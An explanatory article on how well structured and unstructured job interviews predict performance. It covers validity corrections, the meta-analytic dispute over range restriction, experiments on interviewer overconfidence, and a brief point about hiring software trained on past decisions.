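# Do interview and culture-fit scores predict job performance, and what follows for AI trained on past hiring decisions?

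## What does it mean for a hiring score to predict job performance?

Most employers interview applicants, and many interviewers also judge culture fit, meaning how well an applicant's values and manner seem to match the organisation. Psychologists have spent about a century measuring whether such judgements predict how well people do the job. The question now also matters for software that ranks applicants, because this software often learns from records of whom managers interviewed and hired. Its value depends in part on how well those managers' judgements predicted later performance.

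### One applicant's record

Ana, an invented applicant, applies for a front-desk job at a benefits office. Two hundred people send résumés. A recruiter reads them and invites forty to interview, so the office's database now holds a résumé and a yes-or-no interview decision for each applicant.

Ana could have one of two kinds of interview. In a structured interview, the employer writes job-related questions in advance, puts the same ones to every candidate and scores the answers on a fixed scale. *Structured Interviews* (2008), a manual from the US federal government's Office of Personnel Management (OPM), describes a method that typically covers four to six competencies. In one sample question, on interpersonal skills, the interviewer asks the candidate to describe dealing with people who were difficult, hostile or distressed, what the candidate did and what the result was. Interviewers rate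 each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with example answers that experienced staff and supervisors agreed on beforehand. Ana gets five ratings, with an average of, say, 3.8.

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer chooses the questions and forms an overall impression. Candidates may get different questions, and interviewers don't have to agree on what counts as a good answer. The interviewer may record the impression as a score, in notes, or not at all. Federal managers often hold a final interview to check a candidate's qualifications before deciding, but OPM observes that they typically don't score it, which leaves the hiring decision as the only record of the interview.

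The office then makes offers to eight of the forty. Ana accepts, and the office adds the offer, her answer and her start date to her file. Some months later her supervisor gives her work its first rating, a 4 out of 5. The office will have ratings like this only for the applicants who took the job.

"Criterion" is psychologists' term for the outcome that an employer wants a hiring score to predict. Brogden's *A New Coefficient* (1949), a paper from the US Army's personnel research section, held that an organisation's objectives determine what an adequate criterion is, so a firm might use production and a school might use academic achievement. Supervisor ratings are the usual choice, but *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching module from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists a supervisor's liking for a subordinate among the things that distort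 them.

Suppose the office later buys software that learns from its files. Somebody has to decide what the software should learn to predict. The recorded answer for each past case is the training label, and Ana's file contains several possible labels. The invitation, the interview score and the offer are hiring labels, because they record what people decided about her. The supervisor's rating is a performance label, because it records what happened after she started. A model trained on offers learns which applicants this office's managers favoured. Psychologists usually use a correlation to test whether those applicants also do the job well.

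### What a correlation is worth to an employer

Criterion-related validity, or "validity" for short, is the correlation (r) between a hiring score and the criterion. At r = 0, a straight line through the scores does not help predict performance, and at r = 1, the score predicts performance perfectly. A negative r means that higher scorers tend to perform worse. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate an average validity of .42 for structured interviews and .19 for unstructured interviews, with overall job performance as the criterion.

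An example shows what .42 means in practice. It assumes that interview scores follow a normal curve and that expected performance rises in a straight line with the score. It measures both in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread; on a normal curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. The employer hires the top 20% of applicants by score. As Brogden explains, the average score of everyone above a cut-off equals the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the proportion of people above it. For the top 20%, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above the average and the curve's height there is 0.28, so those hired score on average 0.28 / 0.20 = 1.40 standard deviations above the average of the pool.

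That is their advantage on the score. Their expected advantage in performance is smaller by the factor r:

expected gain in performance = 1.40 × r

At r = .42 the gain is 0.59 standard deviations, and at r = .19 it is 0.27. If performance is also normally distributed, a worker 0.59 standard deviations above the mean does better than about 72% of the applicant pool, and one 0.27 above the mean does better than about 60%, compared with 50% under random hiring.

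The gain also depends on what share of applicants the employer hires. The table shows the gain, in standard deviations of performance, at three hiring rates. The last column shows the chance that, of two applicants picked at random, the one with the higher score will perform better.

| Validity (r) | Hire the top 50% | Hire the top 20% | Hire the top 5% | Higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
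| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| .19 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 56% |
| .42 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 2.06 | 100% |

The bottom row shows what an employer would get from perfect foresight, and in the three hiring columns every other figure is r times the one in that row. Brogden argued for interpreting r this way, as the share of the possible gain over random hiring that a score delivers. In one of Brogden's examples, 51 people have criterion scores from 1 to 7, with an average of 4.00. The 12 people the predictor puts in its upper category average 4.91, while the 12 with the highest criterion scores average 6.02. Selection therefore gained 0.91 of a possible 2.02 points, or 45%. That percentage equals r whenever the straight-line assumption holds and the two sets of scores have distributions of the same shape.

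The gain from hiring on a score is proportional to r, so by that measure the structured interview is a little over twice as good as the unstructured one. Squaring r gives the proportion of variance in performance that the score accounts for, which is 18% for the structured interview and 4% for the unstructured one. Those figures are correct, but they make the structured interview look almost five times as good.

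The gains in the table assume that everyone who gets an offer accepts it. Murphy (1986), in *When Your Top Choice Turns You Down*, pointed out that when candidates decline, the employer has to move down the list, so the people who start work almost always have lower average ability than the people who first received offers. An employer whose best candidates have other options should expect a gain of less than 0.59.

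The last column comes from a different formula. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, set out to express a correlation as a probability that needs no statistical training to understand. For two people drawn at random, the chance that the one with the higher score also has the higher performance is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. This comes to about 64% at r = .42 and 56% at r = .19. Dunlap's own illustration, which Wuensch (2015), in the teaching note *CL*, retells, uses data that the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1896 on the heights of fathers and sons. The correlation there was .40, so if Joe is taller than Sam, the odds are 63% that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. A good structured interview predicts job performance about as well as a father's height predicts his son's.

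This formula requires a stronger assumption than the first, that score and performance are jointly normal. This means that each follows a normal curve, and so does every weighted sum of the two. Ratings on a five-point scale bunch up and produce ties, so the percentages are approximations. It is also unclear whether the step from 3 to 4 on a rating form represents as much extra performance as the step from 4 to 5. Brogden thought this would probably be impossible to settle for ratings, though counts of items produced don't have this problem.

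Even the better of the two interviews leaves most of the uncertainty about how any one person will perform. Under the same assumptions, the standard deviation of performance among applicants with identical scores is √(1 − r²) times that of the whole pool, or 91% of it at r = .42. An employer who fills hundreds of posts can still gain a good deal from using such a score, but it would be a poor basis for confidence about Ana in particular.

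### Two corrections

The figures of .42 and .19 are estimates of operational validity, which is the correlation between a hiring score and job performance among applicants, if performance were measured without error. The benefits office wants to know this number, but if it correlated interview scores with ratings among its own staff, it would probably get a lower one. Two formulas are used to estimate operational validity from that raw correlation.

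The first deals with noise in the criterion. Two supervisors who rate the same employee will not fully agree, and the lower the correlation between their ratings (the interrater reliability), the more of each rating is one person's idiosyncratic view. Sackett and colleagues cite average reliabilities of .61 for non-managerial jobs and .46 for managerial ones. Objective measures are also noisy. In an earlier study of supermarket cashiers that they describe, the number of items a cashier processed per minute in one week correlated .80 on average with the same cashier's figure in another week.

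Noise of this sort pulls the observed correlation down by a known factor, so the correction, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, divides by that factor:

corrected r = observed r / √(criterion reliability)

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, is the technical paper behind the .42 and .19. One of its inputs is an average observed correlation of .36 for structured interviews. If the job performance ratings have a reliability of .60, the corrected correlation is .36 / √.60 = .46. A reliability of .60 raises every correlation by 29%, and .52, which other researchers have preferred, raises it by 39%. The less reliable an employer believes its ratings to be, the higher the corrected correlation for its interviews.

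The second formula deals with range restriction. The office has ratings only for people it hired, and if it hired on the interview score, nearly all of them scored well, so their scores vary less than the applicants' did. Sackett and colleagues calculate that hiring the top half of a pool strictly on a score leaves a group whose scores have only .60 of the original standard deviation. The data are missing the low scorers whose poor performance would have shown that the score predicts performance, while everything else that makes performance vary is still there. This lowers the observed correlation.

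Write U for the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired. The standard correction for direct range restriction, which the psychologist Robert Thorndike set out in 1949 from earlier work by Pearson, is

corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

In *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction*, Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017) work through a case in which the correlation among staff is .30 and hiring has halved the spread of scores (U = 2). The formula gives .60 / √1.27 = .53.

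An employer can apply both corrections, but the order matters because selection also affects the reliability of the ratings. When the reliability figure comes from current staff, as it usually does, the reliability correction goes first. If the criterion reliability among staff in this example is .60, Brown and colleagues arrive at .64. The corrections alone have then more than doubled the raw correlation of .30. This is legitimate if the inputs are right, but a published validity figure depends heavily on what its authors assumed about reliability and U. It is also less certain than it looks, since correcting a correlation increases its standard error.

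Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, give two conditions for the range restriction formula. Performance must rise in a straight line with the score, with an even scatter around the line, and the employer must have selected on that score alone. Le and Schmidt (2006) call this formula by far the most widely used of Thorndike's three corrections, but Sackett and colleagues consider the situation it fits "exceedingly rare" in hiring. Managers nearly always weigh something else, such as a résumé, a reference or a hunch. When they do, range restriction is indirect, and the formulas for it need more information, such as how strongly the interview score correlates with the basis on which the employer actually selected. That information is often missing, and researchers disagree about how much to correct without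 it.

### Predictive and concurrent studies

Validity studies can be predictive or concurrent. OPM's *Assessment Glossary* defines a predictive study as one in which the employer tests applicants and evaluates their performance later, usually after six months or more on the job. In a concurrent study, the employer tests current employees and evaluates their performance at the same time.

In a predictive study, the benefits office would keep its forty interview scores, wait for the new staff to receive ratings, and then correlate the two. The cleanest version keeps the scores out of the hiring decision. The US Employment Service did this in some of its studies of an aptitude test by testing applicants at its own offices and withholding the results from employers. In a concurrent study, the office would give its current desk staff the interview this month and compare their scores with the ratings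 already on file, so it would have an answer in weeks.

Testing current staff is quick but has drawbacks. They have less reason than applicants to try hard or slant their answers. The study also leaves out people who did badly and left. And because no applicants took part, the office cannot compute U. OPM notes that employers often substitute concurrent evidence for predictive evidence, and that whether they should depends on the type of measure and on how closely the staff resemble the applicants. Sackett and colleagues report that about 80% of the studies in the large reviews of hiring methods are concurrent. They suggest a compromise that they say textbooks overlook, in which the employer runs the concurrent study, gives the same interview to a group of applicants without using their scores, and calculates U from the difference in spread between the two groups' scores.

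A company's ordinary hiring archive, like the one that holds Ana's record, most closely resembles a predictive study in which the interview score helped decide who was hired. Sackett and colleagues regard range restriction as a particularly important problem in such studies.

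## How well do job interviews predict job performance?

The averages of .42 for structured and .19 for unstructured interviews date from 2022. Before then, the usual figures were .51 and .38, and a reanalysis of the studies behind those figures produced about .56 for both formats. The estimates could differ this much without any change in interviews, because researchers made different assumptions about range restriction and averaged different sets of studies.

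### The older estimates

Each of these figures comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. For *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994) spent eight years collecting 245 correlations from 86,311 people. Of these, 160 correlations, from 25,244 people, concern job performance, and the rest concern performance in training or how long people stayed in the job. A 1984 review had found an average correlation of only .14 between interviews and supervisor ratings, and McDaniel and colleagues write that they too believed interviews had low validity before their study.

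McDaniel and colleagues found that raw correlations with job performance averaged .24 for structured interviews and .18 for unstructured ones. Correcting for noise in the performance ratings raised these to .31 and .23, and also correcting for range restriction raised them to .44 and .33. The evidence for the range restriction correction was thin, because only 14 cases had usable values of U, which compares applicants' spread of scores with that of the people hired. These values ranged from 1.04 to 2.21 and averaged about 1.47. Because those 14 cases might not represent the rest, they ran every analysis both with and without the range restriction correction.

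In 1998 Frank Schmidt, one of McDaniel's co-authors, and John Hunter summarised the evidence on 19 hiring methods in an article cited more than 6,500 times by 2023. It gave estimates of .51 for structured interviews and .38 for unstructured ones. Both come from the McDaniel data but, as Sackett and colleagues point out, only from studies in which supervisors rated staff for research purposes. McDaniel and colleagues trusted these ratings more because supervisors tend to be more lenient when a rating forms part of the company's regular appraisals. This restriction left only 36 correlations, from 3,069 people, for structured interviews. The estimate for unstructured interviews, which was the best known for more than twenty years, rested on nine correlations from 531 people.

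### Why the estimates fell

Sackett and colleagues don't dispute the correction formulas. They object to the values of U that earlier researchers put into them.

Researchers normally estimate U from predictive studies. In many of those, the employer hired partly on the interview scores, which makes U large. The staff in a concurrent study were hired another way, so their interview scores vary less only to the extent that the original hiring method picked people who also do well in the interview.

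Suppose the benefits office hired the half of its desk-job applicants who scored highest on an aptitude test, and now interviews everyone it hired for a validity study. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between ability tests and structured interviews at .30. At that correlation, the staff's interview scores have 97% of the spread that all the applicants' scores would have, so U is 1.03. If the office had instead hired the top half by interview score, U would be 1.66. The table gives U for other cases, using the formulas in Sackett and colleagues' technical paper.

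| Correlation between the original hiring method and the interview | U if the employer hired the top 50% | U if the employer hired the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| .30 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| .50 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| .70 | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| 1 (hired on the interview alone) | 1.66 | 2.43 |

The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues found between different hiring methods were about .50, which keeps U close to 1.1. For U to reach 1.47, the original method would have to correlate about .92 with the interview if the employer hired half its applicants, or .80 if it hired a tenth. Yet meta-analysts routinely took U from the few predictive studies that reported it and applied it to every study, though most were concurrent. The standard formula raises a correlation of .37 to .51 when U is 1.47, but only to .38 when U is 1.03.

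Some critics reply that range restriction is about as severe in concurrent studies as in predictive ones. Sackett, Berry and colleagues respond in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* by citing Schmitt and colleagues' 1984 review of ability tests. In that review, the average raw correlation between test scores and job performance was .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where employers didn't use the test to hire, and .26 in those where they did. These averages cover different jobs and employers, so they are only rough evidence, but they fit the claim that a score's correlation with performance shrinks most when the employer has used that score to hire.

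Sackett and colleagues do not correct for range restriction when they have no sound basis for estimating U. They call this the principle of conservative estimation, and they accept that it will often leave an estimate slightly too low.

They recalculated the interview figures from the part of the McDaniel data that Schmidt and Hunter had used and from a 2014 meta-analysis by Huffcutt and colleagues. Only 10 of the 91 main studies in the meta-analysis are also in the older collection. Each cell below lists the structured interview first and the unstructured interview second.

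| Studies | Raw correlation | Corrected for noise in ratings | Also corrected for range restriction, as first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel data, all job performance studies | .24 / .18 | .31 / .23 | .44 / .33 |
| McDaniel data, research ratings only | .28 / .21 | .37 / .27 | .51 / .38 |
| Huffcutt and colleagues | .36 / .13 | .46 / .17 | .70 / .36 |

The last pair in the bottom row also reflects a lower assumed reliability for the ratings, .52 instead of .60. More importantly, Huffcutt and colleagues assumed that employers in the concurrent studies had hired just 5% of applicants, although the U for their predictive studies implied a rate of about 50%. Sackett and colleagues did not find this assumption credible, and they corrected only the predictive studies, a quarter of the total, for range restriction, which gave .45 and .18. They then averaged these with the .37 and .27 from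 the older data, weighting by sample size, to get .42 and .19.

Dropping the old range restriction correction lowered the 1998 figure for structured interviews from .51 to .37, and the newer studies raised it to .42. For unstructured interviews, dropping the correction lowered the figure from .38 to .27, and the newer studies lowered it further to .19. Overcorrection therefore explains a little over half of the total fall for unstructured interviews.

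The new figures could be too low. Sackett and colleagues describe the most range restriction they think plausible as an average for studies of this kind: the original hiring method correlates .50 with the interview, the employer hired 5% of applicants, and the interview's reliability is .80. Those assumptions raise the estimate from .42 to about .47 for structured interviews and from .19 to about .22 for unstructured ones. Also assuming a reliability of .52 for the performance ratings raises the estimates to about .50 and .23. Generous assumptions can therefore nearly restore the old estimate for structured interviews, but they leave the estimate for unstructured interviews far below the old .38.

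### Do structured interviews really predict better?

Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2013), in *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making*, argue that unstructured interviews may be as valid as structured ones. They reanalysed the McDaniel data with a newer formula for indirect range restriction. Le and Schmidt had applied this formula to part of the same data in 2006 and got validities of .44 for structured interviews and .41 for unstructured ones.

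The newer formula accounts for noise in the interview scores. Two interviewers who see the same applicant on separate occasions often disagree, and they disagree more when the interviews are unstructured. Oh and colleagues put the reliability of interview scores among applicants at .84 for structured interviews and .71 for unstructured ones. Under indirect restriction, the random noise in the scores is as large among the people hired as among the applicants. If the scores of the people hired have only .68 of the applicants' spread (a U of 1.47), the real differences between people must have shrunk by more than that, and most where the scores are noisiest. U for those real differences is about 1.7 for structured interviews and 2.0 for unstructured ones. The unstructured interview therefore gets the larger correction, and the averages become .562 for structured interviews and .556 for unstructured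 ones. With the older formula, the same data give .473 and .343.

Oh and colleagues then checked for missing studies. If none are missing, the results of small studies should scatter widely but evenly around the true average. Among the studies of structured interviews, low results were scarcer than high ones, perhaps because researchers had not published them. A procedure called trim and fill added 19 imputed low results to the 106 actual results, which cut the average for structured interviews to .450. It added none for unstructured interviews, whose average stayed at .556. Oh and colleagues treat the .450 as a sensitivity test, since nobody can check whether the missing studies exist. The scatter could also be uneven because the smaller studies happened to use better interviews.

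Both sides accept that range restriction in hiring is nearly always indirect, but they disagree about its size. Oh and colleagues justify using the indirect formula by estimating that, on average, 73% of the correlations come from concurrent studies or from studies whose interviewers could see test scores. However, they apply the U of 1.47 from McDaniel's 14 cases to all the studies, a step Sackett and colleagues reject. The near-tie between structured and unstructured interviews depends on that step. If U were 1.10, the same formula would give about .39 for structured interviews and .29 for unstructured ones.

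A U somewhat above 1.10 is plausible for interviews. McDaniel and colleagues cite a 1965 survey in which 99% of 852 organisations used interviews to select staff, so most people in concurrent interview studies had probably got their jobs through an earlier interview. When two interviewers see the same person separately, their scores correlate .52 on average, according to figures that McDaniel and colleagues received just before publication. That correlation implies a U of about 1.1 under the formulas behind the table above, and the higher figure of .71 that Oh and colleagues use for applicants implies 1.2 to 1.3. These values are well below 1.47, even though they assume that the earlier interview alone decided who was hired.

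The missing studies are a more serious problem for the structured interview. After the trim-and-fill adjustment, but before any other correction, its correlation with job performance in the McDaniel data is .20, compared with .19 for the unstructured interview. On those data alone, it is doubtful that structured interviews predict performance better. The evidence that they do now comes mainly from the newer collection, where the raw correlations are .36 for structured interviews and .13 for unstructured ones, and the gap remains wide even after Huffcutt and colleagues' very large corrections. Oh and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold beyond the McDaniel data.

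The dispute is therefore mostly about unstructured interviews, whose validity is much less certain, with estimates from .19 to .56. For structured interviews, Oh and colleagues' lower estimate is .45, and Sackett and colleagues estimate .42. An employer that uses structured interviews can expect a validity of around .4 if its interview is typical of those studied.

Researchers on both sides also doubt that the unstructured interviews in these studies resemble everyday ones. Researchers can't calculate a correlation unless the interviewer gives a score, and McDaniel and colleagues note that scoring alone probably made the interviews more structured than usual. They expect lower validity from the short, casual conversations common in business. Oh and colleagues repeat Schmidt's 1993 conjecture that the interviews in validity studies were better planned and perhaps longer than ordinary ones.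 This evidence doesn't cover the final interview that OPM describes, in which a manager records no score.

Employers who want to keep free-form interviews may be able to reduce noise by averaging several of them. Oh and colleagues cite a 2004 reanalysis by Schmidt and Zimmerman, which calculated that the average of three or four independent unstructured interviews would be about as valid as one structured interview. This holds if the two formats differ mainly in reliability, but newer data give some reason to doubt that they do.

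### How much interviews differ from one another

The validity of the benefits office's own structured interview could be well above or below the average of .42. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of structured interviews has a standard deviation of .19 across studies, after removing the variation that they attribute to chance and to differences in measurement error. The middle 80% of validities run from .18 to .66. An employer that hires the top 20% of applicants would gain 0.25 standard deviations of performance at the low end of that range and 0.92 at the high end.

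For unstructured interviews, the standard deviation of validity is .16, and the same interval runs from −.01 to about .39. Roughly one in ten would therefore have zero or negative validity. If both sets of validities follow normal curves, a randomly chosen structured interview predicts performance better than a randomly chosen unstructured one about 82% of the time, and worse about 18% of the time.

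Part of this spread may come from the studies rather than the interviews. Many reports give little detail about what "overall performance" covered, and some used a single rating without recording what supervisors were told to consider. But the label "structured interview" also covers very different procedures, and some employers design theirs more carefully than others. Sackett and colleagues suggest using the averages to identify methods that are likely to work, and they advise against treating those averages as the expected result in any one workplace.

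The content of the questions seems to matter. McDaniel and colleagues found a corrected validity of .50 for situational interviews, which ask applicants what they would do in a given situation, and .39 for other job-related interviews. Psychological interviews, in which a psychologist tries to assess traits like dependability, averaged .29. All of these figures include the disputed range restriction correction, and those for situational and psychological interviews are based on only 16 and 14 correlations. Other results in the same data are harder to explain. Single interviewers did better than panels (.43 against .32), and interviewers who had seen applicants' ability test scores did worse than those who hadn't (.26 against .45), although they had more information. McDaniel and colleagues call the finding about test scores tentative, because for most of the correlations they didn't know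 whether the interviewer had seen any.

How well interviews predict performance also depends on how performance is measured. In the McDaniel data, structure made almost no difference to predictions of performance in training, where the averages were .34 for structured and .36 for unstructured job-related interviews. Interviews of all kinds predicted ratings that supervisors made for research better (.47) than ratings from the company's own appraisal system (.36). Personnel files normally contain appraisal ratings, so a firm that checks its interview scores against its own files should expect a weaker result than a research study would give.

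An interview could predict overall performance well without telling particular qualities apart, so the overall averages of .42 and .19 don't show whether interviews measure the qualities they are meant to measure. A high rating for Ana's interpersonal skills might predict how she handles distressed claimants, or it might only reflect a good general impression that also raised her other four ratings. In 1994 McDaniel and colleagues could not analyse qualities separately, because too few studies reported them that way. *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) is a more recent meta-analysis of this question. It covers task performance, meaning the core duties of a job, and contextual performance, which includes helping colleagues.

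### Interviews compared with tests and work samples

Employers have alternatives to interviews. In a work sample test, applicants do part of the job, such as processing a mock benefits claim. A job knowledge test measures what they know about the work, and a cognitive ability test assesses general reasoning. The table shows Sackett and colleagues' estimates beside the 1998 estimates. The "low end" column gives the validity that about nine in ten studies would exceed. The last column gives the gap between the average scores of White and Black test-takers, in standard deviations. A large gap tends to produce adverse impact, a substantially lower selection rate for a legally protected group.

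| Method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Low end | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 | 0.54 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 | .21 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 | 0.32 |

Structured interviews predict job performance best on average, but job knowledge tests and work samples predict it better at the low end of their ranges, so a cautious employer might reasonably prefer either of those two. Some of the group gaps were measured in current staff or mixed samples and could differ among applicants.

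The estimates fell for different reasons. The 1998 figure for work samples came from a 1974 review. Sackett and colleagues replaced it with the figure from a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies, 53 of them concurrent. That meta-analysis also did not correct for range restriction. The figure for ability tests fell largely because of a change in the range restriction ratio, U. Hunter had used a U of 1.5 for the US Employment Service's aptitude test, even though employers in the studies he used had not seen the scores. A later set of 264 studies of the same test gives a U of 1.06.

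The validity estimate for ability tests may still be too high. A meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century, which Sackett co-authored, found an average validity of .23. Ones and Viswesvaran, two critics of the new estimates, suspect that many of those studies aimed to show that a new test improved on ability tests, which could have biased the results. In their reply to commentaries, Sackett and colleagues report a preliminary check that found no difference in validity between studies with and without that aim.

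In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), including Oh and Le, call the new ranking flawed and misleading. They object that Sackett and colleagues corrected some methods for range restriction but not others. A difference between two methods may then be real, or it may come from unequal restriction, unequal correction or some mix of these, and they use simulations to show that this can lead to wrong choices. They also object to ranking interviews against ability, because an interview is a way of collecting information, while ability is a quality of a person that interviews can measure to varying degrees. Their alternative, considered estimation, would apply range restriction corrections consistently across methods, separate the results by the quality measured, and show how much the conclusions change under different assumptions.

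Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) respond in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that "conservative estimation" has a narrow meaning and that most of these complaints are unrelated to it. They also defend their comparisons against both objections. In an earlier reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, the same team explained that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists, but that studies often don't report how participating staff were originally hired. A uniform correction would have to assume how they were hired.

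The partial correction made little difference for structured interviews. In the Huffcutt data, the estimate was .46 with no correction for range restriction and .45 after Sackett and colleagues corrected the predictive studies and reweighted the results. They made no such correction for job knowledge tests, whose estimate of .40 might rise if someone could make one, so the lead of structured interviews, .42 to .40, means very little. Their larger lead over ability tests depends on whether Hunter's U of 1.5 was as inaccurate as the later studies suggest.

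Structured interviews look useful under both the older and newer validity estimates. Sackett and colleagues combined six hiring methods in a regression, which weights each method by what it contributes alongside the others. The structured interview's weight was .38 with the older estimates and .39 with the newer ones, while the weight for cognitive ability fell from .40 to .23. With the newer estimates, leaving out the ability test lowers the combination's validity only from .61 to .56.

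Practical limits can matter more than a difference of a few hundredths in validity. Work samples and job knowledge tests suit applicants who already know the work, so they are of little use to an employer that trains people after hiring. Ability tests are quick to buy and administer, and they predict performance in training well, although nobody has yet rechecked those figures for overcorrection. Structured interviews take staff time for every applicant. The benefits office could manage forty of them but probably not two hundred. For larger pools, Sackett and colleagues point to research on automated scoring of recorded video interviews as one option.

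## Why do unstructured interviews persuade interviewers while predicting little?

Human resources executives tend to trust unstructured interviews more than other ways of screening applicants, even when they know that research favours structured methods. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) cites studies showing this and offers two explanations. One is sensemaking, in which interviewers build a coherent picture of a person from almost anything the person says. The other is dilution, in which irrelevant information tends to make people give less weight to relevant information.

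They illustrate sensemaking with a job candidate who thought she was five minutes early for a panel interview but was actually 25 minutes late. The interview went well, the panel offered her the job on the spot, and one interviewer later praised how composed she had been after arriving so late. Nobody had asked a question that would have tested this impression. The panel could also have read her calm as arrogance.

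### An experiment with random answers

In their main study, Dana and colleagues had 76 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade point average (GPA) for one semester. The interviewers knew the student's age, major, year and course schedule. Before predicting, they also saw the student's GPA up to that semester, and the experimenters told them that this figure by itself was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. Sixty-eight of them also predicted the GPA of a second student, whom they had not interviewed, from the background information alone.

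The interviews came in three versions. In the first, interviewers could ask whatever they liked. In the second, they could ask only yes-or-no or either-or questions, which the student answered honestly. The third used the same format as the second, but halfway through, the student secretly switched to a rule that ignored the question's meaning. The student said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. A student following this rule would say yes to "Do you often miss class?" and no to "Do you often skip class?"

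Predictions correlated .31 with the students' actual grades when made after an interview and .61 when made without one. Interviewers would have done slightly better, at .65, by copying down the student's earlier GPA. They already knew that GPA, but they used it less well after talking to the student.

The correlation was no lower when some answers were random. It was .42 after the partly random interviews, .20 after the honest yes-or-no interviews and .29 after the free-form ones, though differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Interviewers also rated the partly random interviews as no less informative. On a four-point scale, their agreement that the interview had given them valuable information averaged 3.31 after partly random interviews, 3.00 after honest yes-or-no interviews and 3.12 after free-form ones.

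In a second study, 64 students watched a recorded interview instead of conducting one, and this time the random interviews were random throughout. Viewers again rated random and honest interviews as equally informative. The experimenters then told them that half the recordings were random and asked which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched an honest interview, 29 identified it correctly, but 19 of the 32 who had watched a random one also thought it was honest.

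In the second study, however, interviews did not reduce accuracy. Predictions correlated .28 with grades after an interview and .26 without one. Interviews still reduced accuracy when Dana and colleagues pooled the two studies, but that result comes from the first study.

Another 169 students ranked the types of interview by how much each would help them predict grades. Of these, 57% preferred a random interview to none, and 56% ranked having no interview last.

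### Do the results carry over to hiring?

The experiment differs from hiring in several ways. Past grades are an unusually good guide to future grades, and the experimenters gave them to every participant and recommended using them. Few employers have anything comparable. Dana and colleagues note that GPA is measured more reliably than job performance, which may make it easier to predict. The interviewers were students with no stake in the result, though they knew from experience what it takes to get good grades at their university.

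The evidence for dilution is also statistically fragile. The .65 correlation in the first study rests on seven semester averages from five students. In the second study, with eight different students, earlier GPA correlated only .37 with the semester's grades, so an interview had less good information to dilute. If dilution works as Dana and colleagues describe, an employer risks most by adding an unstructured interview to a file that already contains a valid predictor, such as a job knowledge test or a structured interview score. Many federal managers do this when they hold a final unscored interview.

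The evidence for sensemaking is stronger because it comes from both studies and doesn't depend on how predictable grades are. Interviewers felt they had learned something whether or not there was anything to learn. That feeling is therefore poor evidence that an interview works, and there is little reason to think a hiring manager's feeling is any better than a student's.

The experiment also raises a problem with validity figures for unstructured interviews. A correlation of .31 is respectable compared with the averages for job interviews, yet the same people predicted more accurately without the interview. An interviewer who has read a résumé may give a score that predicts performance only because the résumé does. To find out what the interview adds, an employer has to compare interviewers' judgements with judgements made from the file alone.

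Employers rarely discover such mistakes because they don't see how the people they turned down would have performed, but one medical school did. In 1979, after the University of Texas Medical School at Houston had chosen its class of 150, the Texas legislature required it to admit 50 more students. The applicants still available were ones the school had ranked low. Bohnet (2016) recounts in *How to Take the Bias Out of Interviews* that only seven of the 50 it admitted had an offer from another medical school. About three quarters of the difference in ratings between the two groups came from interviewers' perceptions in unstructured interviews, and the rest from more objective measures such as grades.

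By the end of medical school and one more year of training, the two groups did not differ meaningfully in drop-out rates, academic results, clinical performance or honours. The researchers asked whether the school should replace interviews with a lottery among applicants who had passed an academic screen.

The comparison covers real admissions decisions and careers, but it is small. With groups of 150 and 50, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.46 standard deviations or larger. If the interviews had a validity of .19, the accepted group's interview scores would have needed to average 2.4 standard deviations above the other group's to produce a difference that large. At a validity of .42, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations would have been enough. The Houston result therefore makes it unlikely that the interviews were very informative, but it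 can't show whether they were slightly informative or not informative at all.

### Impression management

Applicants also influence interviewers through "impression management". Psychologists use this term for anything people do to control how others see them, whether or not it is deliberate or honest. Applicants use self-focused tactics, such as describing their achievements, to look competent, and other-focused tactics, such as flattery, to be liked.

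*Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) cites a 2009 meta-analysis by Barrick and colleagues in which impression management correlated .47 with interview ratings but only .15 with job performance ratings. Some of the .47 may be legitimate, because a good worker who describes their good work gives the interviewer useful information. But if most of it were legitimate, the correlation with job performance ratings should be higher than .15.

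Peck and Levashina attribute the gap to what each rater knows. An interviewer meets a stranger for a short time and has little way to check what the applicant says, while a supervisor has seen months of work. Their meta-analysis found that self-focused tactics improve interview ratings more than job performance ratings, and that other-focused tactics do the reverse. This complicates the use of supervisors' ratings as the measure of job performance. A person who is good at being liked may get a higher score from the interviewer and later from the supervisor, and the interview will then look more valid than it would if performance were measured by a count of claims processed correctly.

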